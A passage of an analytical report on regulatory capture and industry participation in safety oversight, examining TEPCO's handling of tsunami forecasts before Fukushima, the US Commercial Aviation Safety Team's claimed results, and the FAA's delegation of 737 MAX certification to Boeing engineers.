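| 2008 | Draft model of the Jogan tsunami | 8.9–9.2 m | Surveyed old tsunami deposits |
| 2008 | Government forecast of 2002 | Up to 15.7 m | Asked the JSCE for a source model |
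| 2009 | JSCE method, with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m | Protected some pumps at units 5 and 6 |

In 2010 TEPCO set up a working group to study breakwaters, raised equipment and watertight buildings. TEPCO reported the 15.7-metre result to NISA shortly before the earthquake of 11 March 2011. The water that day reached 14 to 15 metres around units 1 to 4 and 16 to 17 metres at the southern end. It flooded the emergency generators and much of the wiring, so the operators could no longer cool the reactors.

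### The finding of capture

Japan's parliament appointed a ten-member commission to investigate the accident, and its members and staff interviewed 1,167 people. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) blames "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO" and calls the accident man-made. In its full Japanese report, the commission uses the term "regulatory capture" and says the regulators had ended up serving the companies they were supposed to supervise.

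In 1993 the Nuclear Safety Commission, which wrote the safety guidelines, decided that plants need not prepare for a long loss of alternating current, the kind of failure that led to the Fukushima meltdowns in 2011. The investigators found that the commission had asked the power companies to draft the reasons for this decision.

They also found that the power companies had lobbied through their trade federation to delay or soften new safety rules. TEPCO feared that new rules would keep its existing reactors out of service for long periods and weaken its position in lawsuits. It had promised the final report of its safety re-check for June 2009 but internally postponed it to January 2016, and NISA tolerated the delay. Since 2006, TEPCO and NISA had both known that a tsunami above ground level could cut off all power, and that one above the JSCE estimate could disable the pumps and damage the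 core. NISA gave TEPCO no clear instruction to address these risks.

This evidence meets much of Carpenter and Moss's demanding test for capture. The lobbying shows intent, and the 1993 decision shows industry influence on a rule meant to protect the public. It is harder to tell how much of NISA's passivity the lobbying caused, because the commission gave other reasons for it, including NISA's weaker expertise, its place inside a ministry that promoted nuclear power, and its fear of lawsuits over reactors it had already declared safe.

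One of NISA's lapses doesn't fit the theory. After the attacks of September 2001, the American regulator ordered plants to prepare equipment and training for a total loss of power. NISA learned of these measures but did not tell the power companies. The commission thought the accident might not have happened if NISA had told the companies and required them to take the same measures.

The evidence of capture also mostly concerns the regulators' behavior. It doesn't show that the companies' engineers kept the Fukushima source off the society's maps in 2002 to save money. The engineers may have honestly thought that a place with no record of such earthquakes was unlikely to have one.

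### Was the forecast good enough to act on?

TEPCO's former executives said the forecast was too unreliable to act on, and others doubted it too. The Central Disaster Management Council, which coordinates the government's disaster planning, left it out of its tsunami work in 2006. Fukushima Prefecture's 2007 flood map showed a tsunami of about 5 metres at the plant, slightly less than the design height.

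The forecast also underestimated the size of the earthquake. The 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and released about 16 times as much energy as one of magnitude 8.2. It broke a much larger area of the plate boundary than the forecast had assumed, so the close match between 15.7 metres and the real flood was partly luck.

But doubt about a forecast is a poor reason to treat its probability as zero. Suppose, using invented figures, that if the forecast was right, such an earthquake would strike off Fukushima and flood the plant once in 500 years, and that an engineer gave the forecast a 10% chance of being right. The engineer should then expect a flood about once in 5,000 years, four times the rate the Reactor Safety Study estimated for core melts from all causes. At that rate, flooding would have been one of the plant's main risks.

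The Science Council reached a similar view without the arithmetic. It concluded that the source off Fukushima was part of the latest knowledge, so engineers should have designed for it, and that an operator should make some response even to findings that most scientists do not yet accept. Watertight doors could have protected the electrical rooms without a huge wall while seismologists continued to argue. The Council thought that TEPCO had neglected this kind of layered protection because, like NISA, it assumed that water would never reach the site.

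### What the courts decided

Prosecutors twice declined to charge TEPCO's executives, but a citizens' panel forced a trial. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted three of them of professional negligence. TRT World's *Japan court acquits ex-TEPCO bosses over Fukushima disaster* reports that the verdict depended on whether they could have predicted the tsunami. One defendant died in October 2024, and on 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of the other two. The law professor Masahide Maeda (2025) considered the decision the expected result under existing case law on negligence.

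In a civil case brought by shareholders, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives in 2022 to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen, after finding that they should have foreseen the disaster and acted. The Tokyo High Court overturned this ruling on 6 June 2025. According to an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat, *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025), the judges did not regard the long-term forecasts as "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures. Hiroyuki Kawai, a lawyer for the shareholders, objected that nobody could ever be liable on this reasoning, because earthquake prediction is still impossible (IMPO, *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*). The shareholders have appealed to the Supreme Court.

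Evacuees also sued the state for failing to make TEPCO act. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2022 that the state was not liable, and lower courts have followed it. In one such case, the judge held that even if the state had ordered a stronger seawall based on the estimates of the time, it would not have kept the water out, according to TRT World's *Tokyo court only holds utility responsible to compensate Fukushima evacuees*. *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026) records that the Supreme Court dismissed appeals in nine more such cases in January 2026. Zhang (2026) reports for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that in September the Osaka District Court again cleared the state but ordered TEPCO to pay some of the evacuees. TEPCO's payments are little evidence of whether the tsunami was foreseeable, since Japanese law makes a nuclear operator pay for accident damage even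 if it was not at fault.

The argument about the seawall has some force. In TEPCO's simulation the water came from the south, so a wall designed around it might have left the front of the site exposed, and in 2011 the sea came over the front as well. A four-year project begun in mid-2008 also would not have been finished by March 2011. But the argument applies much less to cheaper measures, such as watertight doors or the emergency power source on higher ground that the shareholders had in mind.

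The courts also faced a narrower question than a risk study does. A forecast can be too uncertain to justify holding an executive personally liable for 13 trillion yen but still be a good reason to list a hazard and spend money addressing it.

### Who could make TEPCO act

The company's engineers had identified the hazard in detail that outsiders would have struggled to match. A seismologist could say that a large earthquake was possible off Fukushima, but only people with a model of the site could say how deep the water would be around unit 4.

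The failure came after the hazard had been identified. TEPCO's managers judged how seriously to take the 15.7-metre figure, even though their company would have had to pay for the defences. The outside society they consulted had no power to order action and no reason to hurry. NISA had that power, but it did not receive the figure until almost three years after TEPCO calculated it. Its handling of the 9-metre estimate gives little reason to think it would have acted quickly anyway.

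Outside pressure led the operator of Tokai No. 2, a nuclear plant further down the coast, to strengthen its tsunami defences. In 2007 Ibaraki Prefecture simulated tsunamis along its shore, using a technique much like the society's. It estimated a height of 6.6 metres at the plant, measured from the local port's reference level, while the operator's own estimate was 5.8 metres. The prefecture asked the operator to respond, and the operator began raising the walls around its seawater pumps to 7 metres. In March 2011 the water reached 6.2 metres at most, above the operator's old estimate but below the new wall height. The Science Council credits this work with preventing an accident.

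Ibaraki Prefecture didn't license the reactor, but it had calculated its own estimate of tsunami height and could ask the operator to explain the difference. Fukushima Prefecture had also mapped the tsunami hazard, but its estimate was lower than TEPCO's, so it had no grounds to press the company.

Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator in 2012. In 2020, that regulator convened a panel to review its earthquake and tsunami research. The minutes listed academics as outside experts and listed people from a power company and CRIEPI separately as technical specialists. The specialists included Masafumi Matsuyama of CRIEPI, who had been the JSCE subcommittee's chief secretary in 2009.

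## The US Commercial Aviation Safety Team

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team is a voluntary body in which the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), studies accidents together with airlines, aircraft manufacturers and pilots' unions. Its members have shared damaging information about their own operations with the regulator and their competitors, whereas TEPCO kept its most alarming tsunami estimate from its regulator for almost three years.

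The team began in 1997, after 13 major fatal accidents on US airlines killed 841 people between July 1994 and January 1997. In February 1997 a White House commission under Vice President Al Gore set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years and urged government and industry to plan the work together.

Some companies had already started without the government. According to an article in TR News, the founders of an industry safety group chose at first to work only with private firms, including Airbus and General Electric. For ten years, airlines worldwide had been losing about 1.4 aircraft per million flights. If that rate held as traffic grew, the number of crashes would rise.

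### Who sits on the team

Robert Matthews, an FAA analyst who took part for more than ten years, described in AeroSafety World (2007) how the team is organised. It has one chair from government and one from industry. Each member organisation sends a senior official who can commit it to specific actions. An FAA official who later told the Senate Commerce Committee about the team co-chaired it with someone from American Airlines.

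A Commercial Aviation Safety Team overview from about 2008 lists Boeing, Airbus, engine makers, airline associations and pilots' unions on the industry side. The government members included the FAA, NASA and the Department of Defense. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, was only an observer. The overview lists no passengers' group or university. For each type of accident, the team set up an analysis group of 45 to 50 specialists.

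People also moved between industry and government. In October 2007 the team's industry chair, Hank Krakowski of United Airlines, was about to become the FAA's chief operating officer, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2007) reported. Under a separate arrangement, Boeing's engineers make safety findings on the FAA's behalf when the FAA certifies aircraft.

### From crash reports to remedies

The team first listed the US airline accidents from 1987 to 1996 that killed someone or wrecked an aircraft, and assigned each to a single type. It started with the types that had killed the most people. One was controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground without realising the danger. These crashes killed 2,396 people worldwide in that decade, almost a third of all airline deaths.

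The analysis group took ten well-documented crash reports from several countries. For each crash, the group wrote out the sequence of events and marked every point where someone had done something wrong or failed to act, including problems the original investigators had not explicitly noted. They then proposed remedies for each problem and scored how well each remedy would prevent this type of crash.

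Suppose a plane crashes after the crew descends too early in cloud, the air traffic controller doesn't notice, and the cockpit alarm sounds too late. The group would record three problems. It might propose better landing guidance for the crew, an automatic altitude warning for the controller and an earlier cockpit alarm. Any one of these changes might have prevented the crash.

The real group produced 106 possible remedies and compared its results with earlier studies by other organisations. A second group then assessed whether each remedy was technically possible, affordable and practical in daily operations, and whether it could be ready in time, avoid a lengthy regulatory process and gain public acceptance. It settled on eight projects, each with a plan stating who would do what, by when and at what cost.

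The team's list of completed remedies includes better landing guidance, altitude warnings for controllers and a terrain warning system for cockpits. The terrain system uses satellite positioning to compare the aircraft's location with a database of mountains and buildings, and warns the crew of a coming collision. The Flight Safety Foundation (2006), an aviation safety charity, reported that every crash of this type up to then had involved an aircraft without the system, including 15 in 2005. Those aircraft may also have been older or had less well-trained crews, so the system may not explain the whole difference. Still, the absence of such crashes among equipped aircraft is strong evidence that it helped.

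The airlines later found a weakness in these warnings by pooling data from ordinary flights. At Reno, Nevada, the alarm often sounded when there was no danger, and pilots who hear many false alarms may start to ignore them. The planned solution was better guidance to keep aircraft further from the mountains. The problem had not yet caused a crash, so crash reports could not have revealed it.

Industry's conflict of interest is more of a concern in the choice of remedies. The analysis groups proposed over 900 remedies for all types of accident, and the plan in the 2008 overview had 70 projects. Many proposals overlapped, so the smaller number alone isn't evidence of bias. Matthews writes that the rejected proposals would have cost far too much for little extra safety. The companies that would have had to pay for many of them helped make that judgement, though it may well be correct. The question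 about regulation also favoured remedies that companies could adopt without a new rule.

### The 83% claim

The best-known claim about the team's results is that the fatality risk of US commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. NASA's *Aviation Safety Takes Center Stage* traces this figure to the airlines' trade association, which cited it when nominating the team for the 2008 Collier Trophy, an aviation prize that the team won.

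ICAO's *Fatality Risk Overview* explains how the team measures this risk. A crash that kills everyone on board counts as 1, and one that kills half of them counts as 0.5. The team adds up these fractions and divides the total by the number of flights. From 1987 to 2000, US airlines had 43.9 "full planeloads" of deaths in about 118 million departures:

43.9 ÷ 118,000,000 ≈ 1 in 2.7 million

This is the chance that a person on a randomly chosen flight would die in an accident. The team leaves out hijackings and other security events, so the attacks of 11 September 2001 do not affect the trend.

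NASA's account does not explain how the 83% was calculated. The team's overview charts five-year averages and gives a fall of 82% from 1996 to 2007, so the 83% probably comes from the same series. If so, the 1998 baseline is an average for 1994 to 1998, which includes the run of crashes that led to the team's creation. The risk would probably have fallen somewhat from such a bad period even if nobody had acted.

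Short periods can be very misleading here. NTSB's *Accidents, Fatalities, and Rates, 1989 through 2008* shows deaths aboard US airliners falling from 276 in 1989 to none in 1993, four years before the team was formed.

The government's official measure shows a smaller improvement. The White House goal was for the rate of fatal accidents, and the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Performance and Accountability Report* records that the country missed it. In 2007 the three-year average was 2.2 fatal accidents per ten million departures, 57% lower than in 1997 but above the target of 1.0. The department's *Percentage of Performance Targets Met or Not Met* shows that the rate had fallen to 1.7 in 2005 before rising again.

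The two measures differ so much partly because the official one counts every fatal accident equally. In 2007 a mechanic died after falling from the door of a parked Boeing 737. That counted as one fatal accident, the same as a crash that killed hundreds, but it added almost nothing to the fatality risk.

The department used this problem to justify a new measure, deaths per 100 million people on board. The objection to the old measure was reasonable, but the department changed it when the target was already out of reach. Even two years without a fatal accident would not have met the target. The statistician Barnett (2007) writes in *Measure for Measure* that there was also no agreed alternative.

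| Source | What fell | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Transportation | Fatal accidents per departure, three-year average | 1997–2007 | 57% |
| AeroSafety World | Fatality risk, as estimated from the team's projects | Up to September 2007 | 73% |
| Commercial Aviation Safety Team | Five-year average on the team's chart | 1996–2007 | 82% |
| NASA | Fatality risk, as claimed in the prize nomination | 1998–2008 | 83% |

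Longer periods give a fairer test because one bad year matters less. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023) counts 13.9 planeloads of deaths over those 23 years, or about 0.6 a year. The average for 1987 to 2000 was about 3.1 a year, so the rate fell by about 81%, not adjusted for changes in traffic. The team produced both counts, but fatal airline crashes are public and would be hard to hide, so the improvement seems to have been large and lasting.

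### How much credit the team deserves

The FAA doesn't attribute the whole fall to the team. Its *Out Front on Airline Safety* also credits "new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". Other accounts omit this qualification. For example, *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan*, from the online aviation safety library SKYbrary, attributes an 83% fall to the team's remedies alone.

Aviation was changing in many other ways at the time. Jet engines had become so reliable that many pilots never saw one fail. *Safer Skies*, by the pilots' union ALPA, lists several other possible causes of the improvement, including new kinds of crew training and a requirement that airlines have safety directors.

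Flying also became safer in the rest of the world. William Voss, the president of the Flight Safety Foundation, calculated that the world would have had 30 major accidents in 2006 at the 1996 rate. It had 11, a 63% reduction similar to the fall in the American fatal accident rate. This comparison probably understates the team's effect, because other countries copied its work. China agreed to adopt 27 of its remedies, and more than 12,000 pilots in the Americas received training based on them.

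The 73% in the table comes from a model the team used to estimate its own contribution. A permanent data group scored past accidents by severity and estimated how far each project would reduce the risk of each one, so the figure depends on the judgement of people assessing their own work. Even if it is right, the projects would have left 27% of the original risk, whereas the claimed 83% fall left only 17%. The two figures have different baselines, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that luck or other improvements also played a part.

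The effect of joint staffing is even harder to judge, because no similar team worked without industry. The best evidence for its value is in hazard identification. US Airways learned from its own flight recordings, not from a crash or pilots' reports, that many of its aircraft were approaching Charlotte, North Carolina, too fast and too steeply. The FAA then changed the approach procedure. A government team could have analysed the same recordings, but it would first have had to get them from the airline.

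Joint staffing probably also made remedies easier to carry out, since the officials who agreed to a project could commit their own companies to it. The 83% figure doesn't measure this effect.

### Why the companies shared their data

A crash can hurt the whole industry, because frightened passengers may avoid flying. The team's data group estimated that accident risk cost an average of $90 per flight, or about $1.05 billion a year across US airlines. It expected the plan to save more than $670 million a year. The plan would cost government and industry $540 million over 13 years.

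An airline that reported a hazard to the team could expect its competitors to split the cost of dealing with it. TEPCO had much weaker incentives to share information about hazards, because it would have had to pay for its tsunami defences alone.

The rules also made it safer to share information. Members could speak in confidence, and nobody could pass on sensitive data without the owner's consent. The team created a system that pools data from many airlines, and the FAA can remove identifying details before it releases any findings. The FAA testified that the data eventually represented 99% of US airlines' commercial operations. The FAA's voluntary reporting programmes generally protect people from punishment for honest mistakes they report, but not for deliberate or reckless acts.

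Companies could also reject a remedy unless a separate regulation required it, so an airline that reported a problem didn't automatically commit itself to an expensive repair. However, this freedom let companies decline remedies that would benefit passengers but reduce profits.

### What outsiders cannot check

This candour comes with secrecy. FAA's *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) proposed to keep the team's information from the public indefinitely. The proposal covers minutes, unfinished risk analyses, and records of which companies adopted a remedy and whether it worked. It makes exceptions for matters such as crime, falsified records and reckless conduct. By the time of the notice, the team was working under a broader body, the US Aviation Safety Team, which also has one chair from industry and one from government.

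The FAA argues that companies would share less if the public could see what they submitted. NATA (2025), an aviation business association, supported protecting the information. Commercial UAV News reported in spring 2026 that the protections were not yet final.

The FAA's argument is plausible, but secrecy removes a safeguard that matters when industry helps judge risks. If the team drops a hazard or rejects an expensive remedy, outside researchers can't examine the reasons. They also can't compare airlines that adopted a remedy with those that didn't, one of the best ways to test whether it worked.

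Even the government's accident investigators have had limited access to the pooled data. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* describes an agreement that lets the NTSB use the data only after an accident in the United States involving a US airline.

Anyone can still count crashes, so outsiders would eventually notice if flying became much more dangerous. But this check gets weaker as crashes become rarer. By 2007 Krakowski thought there were too few accidents for a useful sample, and airlines were looking for early signs of danger in data the public can't see, collected from safe flights.

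## Boeing engineers acting for the regulator on the 737 MAX

Some Boeing engineers make safety findings on the FAA's behalf, which gives them much more power than the company's members of the joint accident team. This delegation came under scrutiny after two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave a false reading.

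### Who the delegated engineers worked for

By the time of the crashes, the FAA had been delegating certification work to industry for more than 50 years. It created the present system, Organization Designation Authorization, in 2005. Under this system, a manufacturer such as Boeing employs and pays a unit of people who check whether its designs and finished aircraft meet the FAA's rules. The FAA supervises the unit, issues the certificate for each new design and remains legally responsible for it.

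The FAA delegates mainly because it has too few staff to do the work alone. According to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a post on the aviation blog View from the Wing, the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, Boeing has at least 40,000 engineers, and the manufacturer has the expertise. Regulators in most other countries delegate too, for similar reasons.

After the crashes, the FAA asked an international panel, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. A former head of the National Transportation Safety Board chaired the panel, whose members came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators. According to its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's unit, while the FAA office that dealt with Boeing had 45, including 24 engineers. The office assigned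 two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. These staff had to supervise Boeing's unit and also check any work the FAA had not delegated to it, and some of them were new to the job.

Boeing's procedures also made it hard for a delegated engineer to talk to the FAA. An engineer with a concern had to try to resolve it inside the unit first. The engineer could contact the FAA directly only to clarify a technical point about an FAA method, and afterwards had to give the unit a summary of the conversation.

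The FAA intended to delegate review of low-risk, well-understood designs and to keep review of anything new or safety-critical for itself. On the MAX, it delegated more as the work went on. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing was responsible for 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft.

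### How Boeing assessed the software

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing mounted them in a different position, which made the aircraft handle badly in some conditions. Boeing corrected this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose rose too steeply, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push it back down.

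Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, and this version could move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees. Flight tests showed that the aircraft also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. In March 2016 two senior managers approved a redesign for those conditions. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit there to about 2.5 degrees, roughly four times the original. At the software's rate of 0.27 degrees per second, a full movement would take about nine seconds.

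MCAS relied on an angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air. The MAX had one of these sensors on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time and didn't compare the two, so a false reading from one sensor could activate it in normal flight.

Boeing's safety assessment classed an unwanted activation as "hazardous", one step below "catastrophic". A failure in this class may occur no more than once in 10 million flight hours. To meet this limit, Boeing's analysts multiplied the chance of a system failure by one in 1,000, their figure for how often the aircraft would be flying in certain unusual conditions. With that discount, the system could fail once in 10,000 hours and still pass:

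0.0001 × 0.001 = 0.0000001

The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that this was not a standard way to show compliance. The discount made sense only if an accident could happen only in those unusual conditions, but both MAX crashes began in the first minutes after an ordinary take-off.

The assessment also relied heavily on the pilots reacting quickly. In line with FAA guidance, Boeing assumed they would respond within four seconds if the stabilizer moved when it shouldn't. MCAS would move the stabilizer about 1.1 degrees in that time, or the full 2.5 degrees if the crew took ten seconds.

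In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and described the result as "catastrophic". More than three years later, Boeing gave MCAS greater authority at low speed. The company recorded the simulator finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but kept its assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

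Boeing did not update the safety assessment after the redesign because it still considered high-speed flight the critical case. When it analysed combinations of failures, it examined only what it thought was the worst case for these sensors, in which one stopped working and the other gave false readings. It had already rated that case as catastrophic, so it saw no need to repeat the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore missed the effects of a single false reading, which was more likely and was enough to cause a crash.

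### What the FAA knew

Boeing had a strong financial reason to make MCAS look unimportant. It wanted pilots of the previous 737 to switch to the MAX without simulator training. Under its contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing would have had to cut the price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. Southwest had ordered 200 and had an option on 191 more, so the cost could have approached $400 million.

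In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, presenting it as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". A Boeing engineer acting for the FAA agreed with the plan, and the House committee found no evidence that this engineer told the FAA about it.

Much of what the FAA did receive was hard to use. Boeing spread its description of MCAS over several documents, many of them revised versions of papers for the previous 737. It sent the FAA a summary of its hazard analysis without the detailed assumptions, and too late for the FAA to influence the design. The certification plans did not mention the extension of MCAS to low speeds. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, but later delegated them to Boeing's unit as well.

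Within hours of approving the redesign in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

Some FAA staff may have had briefings on MCAS, but the international panel could not find out what these contained. Boeing told the committee it had no duty to share the documents recording the slow simulator response. The committee accepted that Boeing's delegated engineers did not always break a rule by staying silent.

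The DOT Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* similarly found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. This is a more serious criticism of the process than a breach would have been, because a delegated engineer could follow the rules and still not tell the FAA about the most important hazard on the aircraft.

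### The engineers who raised the hazard

Several people at Boeing noticed the weaknesses before the aircraft entered service. In 2015 a delegated engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a delegated engineer raised concerns about false sensor readings and whether pilots could cope with repeated activations. Colleagues, particularly test pilots, dismissed the concerns, and the engineer did not report them to the FAA.

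After the same flight, another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague doubted it, but added that a pilot fighting the software could "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", with the stabilizer far out of position, which is close to what happened in both crashes.

| Weakness | Boeing's formal position | Warning inside Boeing | What happened in the crashes |
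|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | Acceptable, because pilots would correct any error | A delegated engineer questioned it in 2015 | One false reading set off MCAS each time |
| Slow reaction | Pilots respond in four seconds | A test pilot took more than ten in 2012 | The pilots struggled amid several other alarms |
| Repeated activation | No worse than a single activation | Two engineers questioned it in 2016 | MCAS activated more than 20 times in Indonesia and four times in Ethiopia |

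In its summary of its review of the repaired aircraft, the FAA (2022) listed safety issues that included the software's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands and its authority over the stabilizer. Boeing's engineers had questioned the first two before the aircraft was certified.

Boeing engineers found the hazard, but the company decided how much it mattered, as TEPCO did with its tsunami calculation. The engineers who raised it seem to have had too little influence. Michael Teal, Boeing's chief project engineer on the MAX, approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had reacted slowly to it. Teal told the committee that he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom formally reported to him.

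At least four delegated engineers knew about the simulator result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Because they represented the FAA as well as working for Boeing, they should have been able to report any warning their managers dismissed.

### The decision to keep the MAX flying

The aircraft that crashed in Indonesia had suffered the same fault on its previous flight. A third pilot, who happened to be travelling in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electric power to the stabilizer. They landed safely, but the captain did not include this step in the log entry. The next crew faced the same fault without that help and lost control.

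On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for dealing with an uncontrolled stabilizer to the flight manual. The order did not mention MCAS. In its own risk analysis, the FAA projected about 15 more accidents over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the software. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

The projection implied that another crash within months was unlikely. If the fleet flew for 40 years, 15 accidents would average one every two years and eight months, and the chance of at least one in the 132 days between the two crashes would be about 13%. The real figure should have been lower, since most of the fleet had yet to be built and the new instructions were supposed to help. The second crash may have been bad luck, but it suggests that the analysis underestimated the danger.

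A risk of that size was still very high for a new airliner. The FAA's temporary solution depended on pilots recognising the fault and responding correctly, which the crew in Indonesia had just failed to do. Also, if a crew following the instructions cut power to the stabilizer before moving it back to a safe position, they had to turn it by hand with a wheel, which the international panel noted could take a lot of force at high speed.

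The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

### Evidence of pressure

In November 2016, near the end of the MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its delegated engineers. Of those who responded, 39% reported "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House committee, whose report describes the 39% as having "perceived" undue pressure in one place and "experienced" it in another. An engineer can perceive pressure on the unit without having been its target. The survey may have overstated the pressure if people with a grievance were more likely to respond, but it may also have understated it if employees who feared retaliation were reluctant to complain in a survey run by their employer.

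Other evidence supports the survey. Based on interviews with Boeing's delegated engineers, the FAA made a formal finding about undue pressure and required corrective action. The international panel also saw signs of such pressure and thought conflicting priorities might explain it. FAA investigators had earlier found a related problem: people who were supposed to represent the agency were representing Boeing instead. A settlement between Boeing and the FAA, which took effect in January 2016, required the two most senior people in the unit to stop advocating for the company.

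FAA employees also reported pressure. In a draft survey from February 2020, 56% of respondents in the FAA's aircraft certification service thought there was too much outside influence on the agency and that it affected safety. In the wider safety organisation, 49% of respondents doubted that the FAA would address safety concerns. The survey followed the crashes, which may have made respondents more critical.

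FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing in two cases, one involving the MAX's rudder cables and the other the Boeing 787's lightning protection. The committee attributed the FAA's poor oversight to "regulatory capture".

The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reports that Republican members called it "partisan". But many of its factual findings agree with those of the international panel and the Inspector General, who had no obvious party interest.

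By Carpenter and Moss's test, the evidence for capture is mixed. The strongest evidence is the overruling of the specialists, because the officials had the relevant facts and still sided with the company. Information asymmetry explains more of the MCAS failure than capture does, since the FAA could hardly have weighed the risks of a redesign its staff didn't know about. Still, the FAA had chosen to delegate review of the documents that might have revealed it.

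### The safety record as a defence

Defenders of delegation could point to an excellent safety record. Two months before the first crash, the FAA announced that deaths per 100 million passengers on US commercial flights had fallen by 95% in 20 years. In May 2019 its acting head, Dan Elwell, told foreign regulators that US airlines had had one passenger death in ten years and 90 million flights. Delegation grew over much of this period, so it didn't prevent a large improvement in safety.

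It is much harder to show that delegation helped, because too much else was improving at the time, which also makes it hard to credit the joint accident team. The record also covers many aircraft that the FAA certified before it set up the present system in 2005, so it partly reflects an older division of work.

The American figures also leave out both MAX crashes, because foreign airlines were flying the aircraft. Worldwide, airliners had about one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. The MAX had two in its first 22 months of passenger service. Even if 400 MAXs had each flown six times a day throughout that period, they would have made only about 1.6 million flights. On that generous assumption, the MAX crashed more than three times as often as the average airliner.

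Regulators had an earlier warning about Boeing's safety assessments from the 787, which had also been developed under the new system. They grounded it in 2013 after two battery fires. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire and that the FAA had missed the omission. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors objected to plans to rely more on checks after certification. They argued that a company with a lot of money at stake would not always make the right safety findings.

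The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged and supervises it well. The FAA had done neither for MCAS, and the panel believed that the agency's involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

If the FAA took back all the work it delegated to Boeing's engineers, it might also lose some of the knowledge used to find the hazard, because those engineers knew how the software behaved in test flights.

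### The 2020 law and Boeing's powers since

Congress tried to fix these problems with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical features, including software that can change an aircraft's flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the assumptions about how people will respond. It must also approve each engineer who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with these engineers' work can face penalties.

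These rules address the main failures on MCAS fairly directly. A company would have to explain the software, and the FAA itself would have to examine the four-second assumption. However, the manufacturer still pays the engineers.

The law also set up an expert panel to examine safety culture and delegation at companies such as Boeing. In its February 2024 report, the panel found that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but that they could still punish a delegated engineer through decisions about pay and layoffs. The panel also found that senior managers and other employees had very different views of the company's safety culture.

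In 2021, the DOT Inspector General doubted that the FAA's oversight could reliably identify the next serious risk in Boeing's unit. The office made 14 recommendations, and the FAA accepted all of them.

The FAA took away Boeing's power to issue airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019, and for the 787 in 2022 after production quality problems. An airworthiness certificate confirms that an individual aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly. According to View from the Wing, FAA officials tried to return this power in August 2023, but the Inspector General found that they had used no objective criteria. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, which halted the attempt.

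In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's wider delegated authority for three years. From September it let Boeing issue some airworthiness certificates again, alternating weeks with the FAA. The FAA (2026) announced that it and Boeing had made comparable findings about production quality over eight months. On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the authority to issue certificates for all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft.

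Alternating the weeks was a sensible test because it let the FAA compare Boeing's inspectors with its own on similar aircraft. But Boeing's staff knew the FAA was watching, and they may become less strict now that the comparison has ended. The FAA says it will continue to inspect and audit the production line.

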